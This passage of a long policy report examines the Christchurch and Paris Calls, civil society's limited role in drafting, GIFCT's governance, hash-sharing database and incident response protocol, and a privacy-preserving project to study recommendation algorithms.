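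The large American platforms joined anyway. They evidently did not need their own government's example to make a voluntary promise.

President Biden's administration reversed both decisions in 2021, joining the Christchurch Call in May and the Paris Call in November.

Since Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration does not appear to have said publicly whether it still supports either Call. The nearest evidence is the White House memorandum *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (January 2026), in which he ordered departments to leave 66 bodies. Neither Call is on the list, but several related bodies are. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* identifies three that work on cybersecurity-related issues, including the Global Forum on Cyber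 Expertise. The list also includes the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the text of the Christchurch Call, reproduced by The Spinoff in 2019, mentions as related work.

The omission is weak evidence of support, because the review behind the memorandum covered treaties and the intergovernmental organisations that the United States belongs to and supports, and neither Call fits that description well. However, the first entry on the list is a voluntary clean-energy compact that companies had also joined, so the list does include at least one arrangement of this kind. The review is still open. The United States seems to remain a formal supporter of both Calls, but it can't be counted on to take an active part.

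### Joining and leaving

Companies can join the Paris Call through an open invitation on the Call's website, which lists no entry test. Admission to the Christchurch Call looks more controlled, since France and New Zealand themselves announced that Zoom and Roblox had joined. But there is no public sign that either Call requires new members to show what they have already done or submit a plan.

Neither Call appears to have removed anyone. The obvious test is X, formerly Twitter, which cut its moderation staff after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Ash told The Spinoff that the Christchurch video appeared there slightly more often after that. His organisation contacted the company, found it responsive, and continued to treat it as a member.

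That was probably the more useful reaction if the aim was to get the video taken down. Expelling X would have ended a working contact, and the conveners would have had little basis for it, since most of the Call's promises lack measures and deadlines. The disadvantage is that a company seems able to stay on the list whatever it does, so being listed is weak evidence of its current conduct.

### Microsoft and the Paris Call

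Microsoft "played a leading role" in creating the Paris Call, according to a report in The Hill quoted by CircleID. ICT4Peace, a non-profit, reported that it had also contributed to the preparation before the launch. No public drafting record seems to exist, so it is hard to say who wrote which parts.

Comparing the Paris Call with Microsoft's earlier proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention gives some indication of the company's influence. The first Paris principle covers some of the same ground in softer language. But the principles leave out the demands that would have constrained governments most, on stockpiled software flaws and independent investigations. Microsoft appears to have secured companies a place alongside states without persuading the states to give up much.

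It also brought allies. The companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord endorsed the Paris Call on the day of the launch.

### Six weeks of drafting

The best inside account of the Christchurch Call's drafting is *Reporting back*, by Jordan Carter, then InternetNZ's chief executive. Carter writes that Ardern's team invited him into an informal advisory group in early April 2019. The group discussed how internet regulation can go wrong, such as by catching legitimate speech or helping repressive governments, and welcomed the plan to keep the Call narrowly focused on violent extremist content. Governments and platforms distrusted each other, and Carter was impressed that New Zealand's diplomats bridged that distrust in six weeks.

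Civil society had much less access than the companies. According to Badiei, who helped present civil society's position paper in Paris, the governments negotiated the commitments with major technology companies and consulted civil society only once the text was final. The digital rights group Access Now similarly objected that the conveners had worked "behind closed doors" and met civil society only a day before they released the Call, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now highlights positive elements & shortcomings of Christchurch call* (2019).

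Carter's account qualifies this but does not refute it. He gave feedback on drafts, and InternetNZ ran an online forum for civil society groups and passed the substance of their concerns to the drafters before the text was final. But having a government-chosen adviser pass on concerns is a poor substitute for letting the groups comment on a draft. Carter wrote that civil society should ideally have been "strongly engaged" in the drafting, and that Ardern acknowledged the shortfall.

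The meeting on 14 May, called Voices for Action, brought together about forty people from research, civil liberties and anti-terrorism organisations. Ardern came earlier and stayed longer than she had planned, and Carter says the discussion influenced what she said to other leaders. The meeting came too late to change the text much, and the definitions the groups wanted were still missing from it the next day.

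On the morning of 15 May, Ardern and the King of Jordan asked a round table of companies and other organisations whether GIFCT could expand and formalise its governance, how to sustain research, and how outsiders could examine algorithms' effects without companies having to reveal proprietary information. Carter thought the companies were willing to make progress on all three questions.

At the summit that afternoon, leaders and executives talked without the press after the opening statements. New Zealand and France let two civil society observers, Carter and Salwa Toko of the French Digital Council, into the room but did not let them speak. Carter called this an uncomfortable privilege because he could not raise the previous day's concerns himself.

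EFF (2019) summed up the complaint as "Nothing about us without us". According to EFF, New Zealand also acknowledged that many rights organisations cannot afford to take part on the scale that industry can, an imbalance that more time would not have corrected. In September, EFF appreciated New Zealand's efforts to include civil society but was still frustrated that the process had sidelined it.

### The Advisory Network

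New Zealand and France responded by setting up the Christchurch Call Advisory Network later in 2019, which groups applied to join. *CIS joins the Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2019), from the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, describes members ranging from free expression groups to organisations working on counter-radicalisation and victim support. Academics and other individuals also belong, as the network's co-chairs explained in VOX-Pol's *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*.

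The network gives independent advice on whether supporters are carrying out their commitments. It cannot make them act on that advice, so publicity is the only real pressure it can apply. In 2023 its members decided against using it.

The most detailed account is the Internet Governance Project's *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023). The project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, left the network over the decision not to publish an assessment of governments' compliance. According to the statement, the network surveyed the signatories, added its own desk research, and showed governments the finished reports. Officials and company staff more senior than those who had dealt with the evaluation then objected. The network was told that if it published, some countries would refuse to deal with it in future, while relations with others would become "more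 senior, more formal and more strained". A majority of members voted not to publish.

The Internet Governance Project concluded that the network offered "only the appearance of accountability". It credited France and New Zealand with good faith but accused other governments of rejecting critical advice, and fellow members of staying quiet to protect their access. This is one side's account of a bitter disagreement. *Christchurch Call pressured its advisory network not to release critical reports* (Crump, 2024) drew on this account when New Zealand's government was deciding the Call's future.

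The majority had a reason for its choice, because if governments had stopped answering, the network would have had one set of critical reports and little chance of producing another. But the decision is very damaging because the same threat would work against every later evaluation, and an adviser that needs the consent of the governments it assesses can't be a reliable check on them.

The network did make some findings available. New Zealand's Vine library catalogues a report from the network's first independent evaluation, which began in 2022 and covers supporters' work. The report's executive summary describes the Call as an influential convening body. It is unclear how much of the withheld material the report contains.

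Members have been more cautious in public. In InternetNZ's *Realising the potential of the Christchurch Call*, a representative encouraged governments and companies to "take advantage" of the network's expertise, which suggests they had not been using it fully.

The move to a foundation in 2024 reopened the question of the network's role. Badiei wanted the foundation's rules to define what civil society does and to give the Call's community a say in choosing the board. Her model was ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, where different groups of participants have written roles and help choose directors. The foundation's funding was another reason to want clear rules. The *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* announced that members of the Call's community had already pledged funds, and that community includes the companies whose promises the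 foundation follows up.

### Who needs to be in the room?

The argument for giving companies a central place is that they are able to act. The Christchurch Call appeals to actors "with influence over this issue". When the attack began, only Facebook could cut off the broadcast, and each platform controlled the search for copies on its own service. Governments could have issued a declaration alone asking for faster removal, but the companies would have had no part in working out how to do it.

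Ash goes further, telling The Spinoff that when companies set the rules alone or governments regulate alone, the result is generally worse both for free expression and for dealing with the content. He gave no comparison to support this, and he runs a forum that depends on its being true. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety* (Ash, 2026), he warns that such forums are under strain as attention and resources move to AI.

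Choosing participants for their influence leaves out people who are affected by the decisions but cannot carry them out, such as survivors of the mosque attacks and people whose lawful posts a filter blocks. According to InternetNZ, the Advisory Network has continued to urge supporters to give affected communities a central place in the Call's work.

Smaller states have a similar problem. Senegal was the only African country among the 17 at the launch, and no Latin American country was included. The 31 countries that joined that September could accept the existing text or stay out. New Zealand, also a small state, led the whole process, but only after an attack on its own soil and with France as a partner.

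There was still good reason to include the companies. They know what their systems can do, and commitments written without them would probably have been less practical. The stronger complaint is that companies could negotiate the commitments, while most civil society groups saw them only when they were finished. The rush to meet in May 2019 explains this, but the supporters have since had years to reopen the text with the Advisory Network present. When Luxon and Macron launched the foundation in May 2024, the Call had 25 commitments, the same number as at its launch.

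## What did companies do to stop attack videos from spreading?

The companies did most of their visible work on attack videos through GIFCT, their industry body. After the Christchurch Call, they made GIFCT a separate organisation, opened its database to footage from lone attackers, and wrote the crisis protocol they had promised in their nine steps. In the 2022 attack in Buffalo, New York, the platform cut off the live broadcast about two minutes after the first shooting, but copies still reached millions of people.

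### GIFCT becomes a separate organisation

Until 2019, GIFCT was a consortium run by its member companies. On 23 September that year, while Ardern and Macron were meeting company and government leaders at the United Nations, it announced it would become independent, with its own executive director and staff. It linked the change to the nine steps and said Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp were joining (GIFCT, 2019). GIFCT registered as a non-profit in the United States and named Nicholas Rasmussen, a former head of the US National Counterterrorism Center, as its first full-time executive director (GIFCT, 2020).

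Companies sit on GIFCT's operating board, which supplies the budget. Its Independent Advisory Committee includes governments, international bodies and civil society, and civil society holds the majority, according to GIFCT's *FAQs*. The first governments to join the committee were those of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. The Trump administration agreed to advise GIFCT four months after declining to join the Christchurch Call.

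Outsiders doubted how independent GIFCT would be. Defense One's *Big Tech Bulks Up Its Anti-Extremism Group* (2019) reported that some industry watchers wondered whether it would be allowed to do more than convene meetings, and CNN (2019) noted that the large technology companies would fund it. GIFCT has done more than hold meetings, but Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still have permanent seats on its board. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) says the other members fill up to two more seats by annual election, and Discord and Twitch won them for 2026. GIFCT therefore still depends on the industry, though no longer on any single company.

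The advisory committee has less power. Its chair wrote in the same report that members were "unanimous" in wanting "more dynamic and collaborative exchanges" with GIFCT and its board, which suggests they were not getting enough. On 2 October 2026 GIFCT and the board announced that they would change how they work with outside groups.

GIFCT is a small organisation. Members and outside donors contributed about $3.8 million in 2025, the year it made membership dues compulsory. It spent about $3.2 million, of which only $216,000 went to the database and incident response. Members run their own matching software and employ their own moderators, so the full cost of the work is much higher.

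#### Membership rules

The Christchurch Call has no visible entry test, but GIFCT does. An applicant has to show that it:

- publicly prohibits terrorist or violent extremist activity;
- can act on users' reports and hear their appeals;
- wants to explore technical solutions;
- publishes regular transparency reports;
- has publicly committed to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles;
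- supports civil society groups that challenge extremism.

These rules overlap heavily with what companies promised in the Call, and they seem to have changed what some companies do. By GIFCT's own count, three platforms published their first transparency report in 2025 while working with its membership advisers, and six made a public human rights commitment. Some of these companies might have taken these steps anyway. Still, a membership condition has an advantage over a promise made on joining, because the company has to meet it before it can join.

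Several of the conditions are easy to meet. A company meets the condition on technical solutions if it "expresses interest" in the database, even if it doesn't use it. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025. Its list of members that use the database or are connecting to it has 23 names, some of which belong to the same company. TikTok, Snap and Roblox, which all joined in 2025, are not on the list.

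X left GIFCT in 2025. GIFCT said X wanted to focus on its internal safety work. X's seat on the board had been controversial. Businessworld, citing the Sunday Times, reported turmoil within GIFCT over X's role after researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism, found propaganda from banned groups on X within ten minutes of searching. Only members can use the database, so X, one of the sites where the Christchurch video had spread, gave up a tool for finding it.

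### How the hash-sharing database works

When a moderator at one member company finds a video of a shooting filmed by the attacker, the procedure is as follows.

1. The company's software computes hashes of the video. The company does not share the video itself or any data about the user who posted it.
2. The company checks that the video meets GIFCT's inclusion rules and attaches labels. These can record the type of content, the group behind it and the attack it shows.
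3. The company adds the hashes and labels to the shared database.
4. A user posts a copy on another member's platform. That platform hashes the upload and compares the result with the database.
5. If the hashes match, the platform flags the copy for human review and decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

GIFCT lets members decide how to use the hashes, including whether to remove a video that matches one, so the same video can be taken down on one platform and stay up on another.

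#### Why edited copies escape

*Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism*, by GIFCT's director of technology (Thorley, 2023), explains the two kinds of hash in the database. One is a cryptographic hash, which matches only the exact file. If someone trims a second from a video or saves it in another format, the new file has a completely different hash.

A perceptual hash (Thorley uses the broader term "locality-sensitive") describes what a picture looks like, so similar pictures have similar hashes. PDQ, an algorithm Facebook developed for images, turns each image into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Software counts the positions where two strings differ and reports a match if the count is below a limit the company sets. A slightly darker copy might differ in a handful of positions. A mirrored copy, or one filmed from a television at an angle, may differ in so many that the software treats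 it as a new image.

Raising the limit catches more of these copies but also flags more files that are not copies. Engineers describe this trade-off with two measures, precision and recall. Suppose a platform has 120 copies of a video, and the software flags 100 files, 90 of which are copies. Its precision is 90 per cent, because 90 of the 100 flagged files were correct. Its recall is 75 per cent, because it found 90 of the 120 copies. According to Thorley, cryptographic hashes have very high precision and low recall, while perceptual hashes give up some precision for better recall.

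When an edited copy doesn't match an existing hash, someone has to find it another way and hash it too, which is why Facebook ended up sharing hashes of more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video. Matching the soundtrack can help when the picture has changed, but in 2023 Thorley still described audio as a gap in the shared database. GIFCT put audio analysis on the agenda of a members' group for 2026.

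Better algorithms would not solve two other problems. CNN pointed out that WhatsApp's design prevents the company from monitoring messages the way Facebook monitors posts. A live broadcast is also new, so no hash of it exists until someone has noticed it.

#### Who decides what goes in

Member companies add most of the hashes in the database, and GIFCT can also add them. Governments have no access, which protects the database from officials who want to suppress a critic's video. Their lack of access also means that only the companies and GIFCT's small staff can check what the database contains.

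GIFCT originally relied on a United Nations sanctions list, which covers al-Qaeda and Islamic State but not lone attackers like the Christchurch gunman. In 2019 it therefore added footage by attackers who broadcast or record their own violence. After a consultation in 2021, it also added attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda documents and links to such material. GIFCT (2022) explained that manifesto writers rarely belong to a known terrorist organisation, although supporters share their texts widely. It worked with outside experts to choose which manifestos to include.

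#### How large is it?

At the end of 2025 the database contained about 2.4 million hashes of about 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. Hashes far outnumber items partly because members use several algorithms, so one video can have many hashes. Tech Against Terrorism, which maintains a separate list, reports 213,512 hashed pieces of content from 53,990 files.

The number of distinct items is the better measure of the database's size, and it has stopped growing. Thorley put it at about 370,000 in March 2023, and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025) put it at 408,000. It was still 408,000 a year later, although the number of hashes had risen by about 123,500. Either most of the new hashes belonged to items already in the database, or companies withdrew about as many items as they added, but the published figures don't show which.

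About 92 per cent of the hashes have a label for the type of behaviour. Of these, 76 per cent are labelled as glorification of terrorist acts and 16 per cent as graphic violence. Glorification, the category that depends most on a moderator's judgement, is by far the largest, as it was in 2020. Members can tell one another whether they agree with a label, but at the end of 2025 only about 2 per cent of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it positive. That is mildly reassuring about those hashes, but companies may not have picked them at random, so it is not evidence that the other 98 per cent are labelled correctly.

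### From first alert to closure

By September 2019 GIFCT had introduced the Content Incident Protocol, its first procedure for attacks broadcast by their perpetrators. GIFCT's *The Incident Response Framework* says the protocol was modelled on the response to Christchurch. Members first used it on 9 October, 16 days after GIFCT presented it at the United Nations.

An attack in Montreal in June 2026 shows how the current version works. In GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026), the sequence is as follows.

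1. **First alert.** Members and GIFCT staff exchange information about the violence and watch for footage by the attacker.
2. **Decision.** GIFCT's operating board formally decides whether to activate the procedure. For Montreal it took effect at 5.38 am Eastern time on 23 June, because such footage was circulating.
3. **Notification.** GIFCT alerts all members, the government of the affected country (here Canada) and its own advisory committee.
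4. **Hash sharing.** Members add hashes of the attacker's videos and images to the database, and each searches its own platform.
5. **Closure.** GIFCT ends the activation when enough time has passed and members report few attempts to upload new versions. For Montreal this was at 4.07 pm on 24 June, after about 34 hours. Members can still add hashes afterwards.
6. **Debrief.** GIFCT publishes a short summary and meets members and outsiders to discuss what to improve.

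Members had added about six distinct items by the time GIFCT closed the Montreal activation. The summary doesn't include how many copies they blocked, how many people saw the footage, or how long after the attack the board made its decision.

The delay may be long. GIFCT's public list, *Incident Response Activity*, puts the San Diego attack of 2026 under 18 May, but GIFCT (2026) gives the activation time as 11.18 am Eastern time on 19 May. If the list shows the dates of attacks, at least eight hours passed between the attack and the activation. The attacker's footage may have surfaced late, and members were free to remove copies before the board made a decision. But in the first hours people make the copies that others later re-edit, so GIFCT ought to publish this interval for every attack.

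One of GIFCT's own working groups agreed. GIFCT's *Handbook on Measuring and Evaluating Incident Response Online* (2023) proposed recording how long it took to activate the framework and to act on content, as well as false positives, meaning harmless files that the software flagged. None of these appears in the Montreal summary.

### The 2025 revision

GIFCT had added further types of activation, including one for recorded videos and one for attacks without footage. In September 2025 it replaced them all with three types, which GIFCT (2025) defines. A Perpetrator Content Incident is for attacks where the perpetrator produced footage or similar material. A Digital Footprint Incident is for attackers who had a significant online presence but recorded nothing. An Incident Advisory is for confused or drawn-out events. Only a Perpetrator Content Incident allows hashes from the attack to be added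 to the database.

The changes drew on an outside review. According to GIFCT, participants were widely concerned that AI-generated content about attacks would become more common. An advisory lets members share information before anyone knows which content is genuine.

GIFCT activated the framework 14 times in 2025, twice as often as in 2024. This doesn't mean that twice as many attack videos were spreading, because 12 of the activations were for events without footage that qualified for hash sharing. The other two followed stabbings that the attackers livestreamed, in Pirkkala, Finland, in May and near Moscow in December. Members exchanged information on 113 violent incidents during the year, so roughly one in eight led to an activation.

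Activations have since become more frequent, with 21 more on the public list between January and 2 October 2026. Seven were Perpetrator Content Incidents, including three within eight days in September, in Zagreb, Banga (Philippines) and Rome. The attackers in all seven cases had produced material of their own, which is a real change from 2025.

The amount of material varies widely from attack to attack. GIFCT reported about four distinct items for Schongau in Germany, 45 for Trescore Balneario in Italy and 110 for San Diego. For the stabbing near Moscow, GIFCT (2025) reported about 6,681 distinct items, but its annual report lists 6,652 hashes for the same attack. Every item needs at least one hash, so either companies withdrew some hashes later or GIFCT uses "items" and "hashes" loosely.

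### Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo

The first attack to trigger the Content Incident Protocol took place in Halle, Germany, on 9 October 2019. A gunman tried to enter a synagogue on Yom Kippur, failed to get through the door, and killed two people nearby. He broadcast for about 35 minutes on Twitch, a streaming service owned by Amazon, which had joined GIFCT the month before. Twitch said at the time that about five people watched live and about 2,200 more watched the recording in the 30 minutes before it was flagged and removed.

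On 14 May 2022, a gunman killed ten people and injured three at a supermarket in Buffalo. He too broadcast his attack on Twitch. The New York Attorney General's office's *Investigative Report on the role of online platforms* describes the attack as motivated by white supremacist ideology. According to The Root, the broadcast lasted 24 minutes, most of which showed him driving to the supermarket, and Twitch stopped it about two minutes after he first shot someone. Fewer than thirty people saw any of it live. Some news reports, including Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022), give the length as two minutes, but they seem to count only the shooting.

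| | Christchurch, March 2019 | Halle, October 2019 | Buffalo, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Facebook | Twitch | Twitch |
| Length of broadcast | About 17 minutes | About 35 minutes | 24 minutes |
| How it ended | Without action by Facebook, 11 minutes after the shooting began | Without action by Twitch | Twitch cut it about two minutes after the first shooting |
| Audience for the original | Fewer than 200 live, about 4,000 views in total | About 5 live, about 2,200 afterwards | Fewer than 30 live |
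| Copies elsewhere | About 1.5 million uploads to Facebook in 24 hours | No comparable count | More than 3 million views of one copy |
| GIFCT response | Improvised, later called a prototype | Content Incident Protocol | Content Incident Protocol |
| Hashes at the end of 2025 | 90,772 | 32,258 | 46,280 |

The table shows a clear improvement in how quickly platforms acted, but it came late. At Halle, five months after the companies had promised "immediate, effective measures", the broadcast ran to its end and the recording stayed up for another half hour. At Buffalo, the platform acted in two minutes. However, the table covers only three attacks, streamed on two platforms, and an attacker on a service with fewer moderators might have stayed online for longer.

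Cutting the video off quickly also did limited good. BuzzFeed News reported the Attorney General's finding that the video was online long enough for people to copy and spread it. The Washington Post reported that one copy on Streamable, a video hosting site, drew more than three million views before the site removed it. Streamable was not a member of GIFCT at the time and joined in 2024, two years after the attack.

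Gaps in membership can't be the whole explanation. Michigan Public (2022) reports that graphic content from the Buffalo attack or the gunman's writings appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, among other platforms. The companies behind all three were members with access to the hashes.

The number of hashes is a poor guide to how far an attack's videos spread, because it depends on how many versions people made, how many of those the members found, and how many algorithms they applied to each. A 2022 killing in Udaipur, India, has the most hashes in the database, at 119,764, while a shooting in Louisville, Kentucky, which the perpetrator broadcast live, has three.

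### Limits on live video

Facebook announced its main restriction on live video on 14 May 2019, the day before the Paris summit. Under a "one strike" policy, anyone who broke its most serious rules even once would lose access to Facebook Live for a set period, such as 30 days. Rosen gave the example of a user who shares a link to a terrorist group's statement without context. Previously, Facebook had mostly just removed such posts, though it had suspended people who kept breaking the rules.

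The policy was a definite change that Facebook could introduce quickly, but it works only against people Facebook has already caught, so someone with a clean account can still broadcast. An attacker who plans for publicity can also use another platform. The gunmen at Halle and Buffalo both used Twitch.

After the Buffalo shooting, a report by New York's Attorney General, Letitia James, recommended that live video services verify their users and delay broadcasts, as television stations often do. Even a one-minute delay would give software and moderators some chance to act before anyone watched. It might also deter some attackers, since James and New York's governor argued that the Buffalo gunman was "galvanized" by believing that people would watch in real time. But a short delay won't stop a video if nobody recognises the attack, and Facebook's systems failed to detect the Christchurch attack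 throughout the live broadcast. A delay would also make live video less useful to people who film protests or police violence. No large platform appears to have introduced a general delay, and the Christchurch Call doesn't require one.

### Could people still find the Christchurch video?

People could still find copies of the Christchurch attack video years later. NBC News reported in September 2019 that Eric Feinberg, an internet security researcher, had found copies on Facebook six months after the attack. The Guardian reported in November 2022 that clips had reappeared on Twitter and that the company removed them only after New Zealand's government alerted it.

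The Facebook finding is more damaging because an outsider with far fewer resources found copies that the company had missed. Facebook had the original video, had hashed hundreds of versions, and had strong reason to search its platform thoroughly.

Neither finding shows how common the video was. A researcher who searches hard for a banned video and finds ten copies can't tell whether the platform missed ten out of a hundred or ten out of a million. Measuring how common it was would take repeated searches with the same terms, at the same intervals, across the same platforms, and nobody seems to have published any. The Call's supporters could have commissioned them at modest cost.

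Old copies of attack videos can help inspire new attacks. The Buffalo gunman wrote that a clip of the Christchurch video on 4chan, an anonymous message board, had started him towards his own attack. Michigan Public reports that the Attorney General's findings described his writings and videos as an "instructional manual" for the next killer.

### What the transparency reports disclose

GIFCT published its first transparency report in 2019 and has published one every year since. The early reports gave little more than the number of hashes, but the latest breaks them down by label and by attack.

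The latest report describes what is in the database but does not disclose how often a hash matched an upload, how often a match led a company to remove something, or how often a reviewer found that a match was wrong. Thorley accepted in 2023 that counting hashes was only a start and that GIFCT needed to measure the database's effect on its mission and on human rights.

The individual companies' reports are supposed to fill this gap, since the Call commits them to publish the quantity and nature of the TVEC they remove. GIFCT requires less of its members, whose reports have to include only the number of takedowns "in general" and need not give a separate figure for terrorism.

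Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, goes further than that rule. Its figures for Italy in the second half of 2025 show 45 enforcement actions for terrorism and violent extremism against 34 accounts, out of 39,338 actions of all kinds. The median time from detection to final action was under a minute. This excludes the time before Snap detected the content, so a video that had been online for a week could still count as taking less than a minute. The figures also don't include how many people saw the content.

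Facebook has produced a more useful measure by estimating prevalence, the share of all views that go to content that breaks a given rule. It checks a sample of what users see, so the estimate also covers material that its filters missed. However, Facebook makes the estimate itself and uses its own definition of terrorism.

### Wrongful removals and lost evidence

A hash identifies a file but doesn't show why someone posted it. The same ten seconds of attack footage can appear in a supporter's tribute, a news report or a lawyer's evidence, and all three may produce a match. Human reviewers are supposed to tell them apart, but right after an attack, when thousands of copies are arriving and governments are watching, they have a strong incentive to remove everything.

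Sharing hashes can also spread mistakes. If one company labels a documentary clip as glorification, every other company that uses the database may receive the same wrong label. Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, warned in 2020 about "content cartels", in which platforms make joint decisions about speech that outsiders can't examine. GIFCT replies that each member decides for itself. This is formally true, but a small company without terrorism specialists will probably trust a label from YouTube or Meta.

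Human rights groups raised the loss of evidence in a joint letter to GIFCT's new executive director in July 2020. That September, Human Rights Watch reported that about 11 per cent of the social media posts it had cited as evidence in its reports since 2007 were no longer available. Users may have deleted some of them, and nothing links the losses to GIFCT's database in particular. Even so, the losses show that investigators can't rely on platforms to keep such material.

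The database doesn't preserve the videos, because nobody can practically turn a hash back into a video. Each company keeps the original only for as long as its own policy and privacy law allow. After that, a hash can still flag copies of a video that neither the company nor GIFCT can view anymore. Members may withdraw hashes for this reason, but they don't have to. An archive with strict access rules for courts and investigators would help, though it would have to keep the material that everyone else was trying to delete.

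#### The human rights assessment and what followed

GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a consultancy on responsible business, and published it in 2021. It has since made a number of changes:

- It adopted a human rights policy and a code of conduct for the database.
- In 2022 its own staff took over the management of the database and, for the first time, reviewed a sample of hashes.
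- It widened the inclusion rules, partly to reduce the counterterrorism field's bias towards Islamist material.
- In 2024 it worked with START, an American terrorism research consortium, on recommendations for making the database more transparent and accurate. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* promised to carry them out during 2025.
- It opened the board to elected members, which the assessment had recommended. The first two to win seats under the rules of 2024 took them up in 2026.

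These reforms are useful, and the wider inclusion rules matter most for attacks like Christchurch. But the wider rules also make mistakes more likely. Companies can establish fairly easily whether a video came from a group on a United Nations list, but it is often harder to establish whether a video "glorifies" terrorism.

Opening the database to outside researchers would be the obvious next step, but GIFCT has a legitimate reason to be careful. Thorley noted signs that AI systems might be able to reconstruct content from some types of hash, so a leaked copy of the database could expose victims or bring propaganda back into circulation. This is a reason not to publish the hashes, but a few vetted auditors could still compare a random sample with the original files, while the companies have them, and publish the error rate.

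Users whose posts match a hash are in the weakest position. Every GIFCT member must be able to hear appeals, so a journalist whose video is removed can ask that platform to restore it. But GIFCT's report does not list a successful appeal among the reasons for withdrawing a hash. Unless the company also chooses to correct the database, the journalist may have to appeal again on every other platform that uses the database.

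## What came of the promise to examine recommendation algorithms?

Removing an attack video costs a company little revenue, but changing its recommendation algorithm could cost much more, because the algorithm keeps people on the platform, where they see ads. The algorithm's design is also a trade secret. The promise to review these algorithms, and change them where necessary, is therefore a harder test of the companies' commitment than the promise to remove videos. The main project under this promise built a way for outsiders to study the algorithms, but none of its reported findings concern extremism.

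### Why recommendations might matter

*Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, sets out the concern. A recommendation algorithm records what each user clicks on, likes and shares, then shows the user more of the same kind. Users can react only to what the algorithm has already shown them, so its earlier selections shape what it learns next. People also tend to share angry political posts slightly more than other posts. Over time, these two effects together could lead someone towards narrower and more extreme material.

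That is a reason to investigate, and A-B tests give companies a good way to do it. A company randomly divides users into groups, gives each group a different version of the algorithm and compares what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups must come from the algorithm. Companies routinely run such tests to find the version that keeps people on the platform longest. Knott and colleagues proposed using them to find out whether some versions lead users to engage more with TVEC, or with material close to it.

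Every company they surveyed was already studying how its algorithm affected users. By November 2022, only Twitter had published a study of this kind.

### Three years of talks

Progress under the Call was slow. In 2021, two years after the companies made the promise, supporters set up a group on algorithms. The group planned to design a process for deciding which research methods were safe and what information researchers needed.

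Twitter came closest to a real study. Its machine learning ethics team informally offered to run the test that Knott and colleagues had proposed, but wanted to combine it with new privacy software from OpenMined, a non-profit. The talks did not continue.

A GIFCT working group also discussed three possible pilot studies in 2022. One was the A-B test, another would use simulated users to find out which behaviour prompts an algorithm to recommend TVEC, and the third would compare how often an algorithm recommended an item before and after moderators acted on it. Members raised concerns about privacy, consent and cost, and noted that platforms remove TVEC quickly, which leaves little of it to study. No company engineers sat in the group, so it heard technical objections only second-hand. The group recommended meeting individual companies to discuss the A-B test, but as of that November Knott,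 who took part in the group, knew of no planned meetings.

### The Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes

In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced the Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes, with OpenMined as the developer. The first project was expected to take about nine months and US$1.5 million, according to the announcement, which is reproduced in *Christchurch Call Initiative on Algorithmic Outcomes* (Hearn, 2022). Microsoft pledged $500,000, according to OpenMined. In the first test, trusted outsiders were to repeat Twitter's published study using the company's own data.

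RNZ (2022) noted that Facebook and Google were missing from the project. Then Elon Musk bought Twitter, and the NZ Herald reported that the entire team New Zealand had planned to work with was gone, and predicted that the project would probably come to nothing. The project went ahead, but mainly on platforms other than Twitter.

#### How a query works

OpenMined's PySyft software lets a researcher get an answer from data without seeing the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how this worked at the video platform Dailymotion.

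1. Dailymotion loaded its data onto a secure server. The data listed each video's title and tags, and how heavily the algorithm had recommended it.
2. It gave the outside researchers mock data to write and test their code on.
3. The researchers proposed a question: did the algorithm favour sexually suggestive videos? They submitted their code and explained exactly what it would do.
4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and approved it.
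5. The code ran on the real data, and the researchers received only the result.

They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Suppose, for example, that 1 per cent of videos are highly suggestive. If they receive 1 per cent of all recommendations, the algorithm is recommending them in proportion to their number, whereas 3 per cent would be three times their share. The researchers need only those two percentages and never see who watched which videos.

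A researcher who sees only totals can still learn whether a particular user saw a video, by counting its viewers with and without that user and comparing the results. The pilots used differential privacy to prevent this. The software adds random noise to each result, so that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε. The company chooses ε, and a smaller value means more privacy.

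With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so a result can shift the odds that a particular person is in the data by only about a tenth. For a simple count in which each person appears once, the usual method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 here. Researchers could average the noise away by repeating the question, so the company also sets a total "privacy budget". With a budget of 1, researchers could ask ten such questions.

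Adding noise works well for common content. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 100,000, but in a count of 40 it is a quarter of the total. Extremist videos are rare and platforms delete many of them, so the noise makes the results that matter most to the Call the least reliable. Researchers could reduce the problem by using more data or devoting more of their privacy budget to a single question.

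#### What the pilots found

The first phase ended on 11 November 2023. According to *OpenMined*, a description of the tool on the British government's website, four outside researchers sent queries to Dailymotion and LinkedIn. Beers and Toner also mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined's summary of the results covers only Dailymotion and LinkedIn. Microsoft, one of the project's funders, owns LinkedIn.

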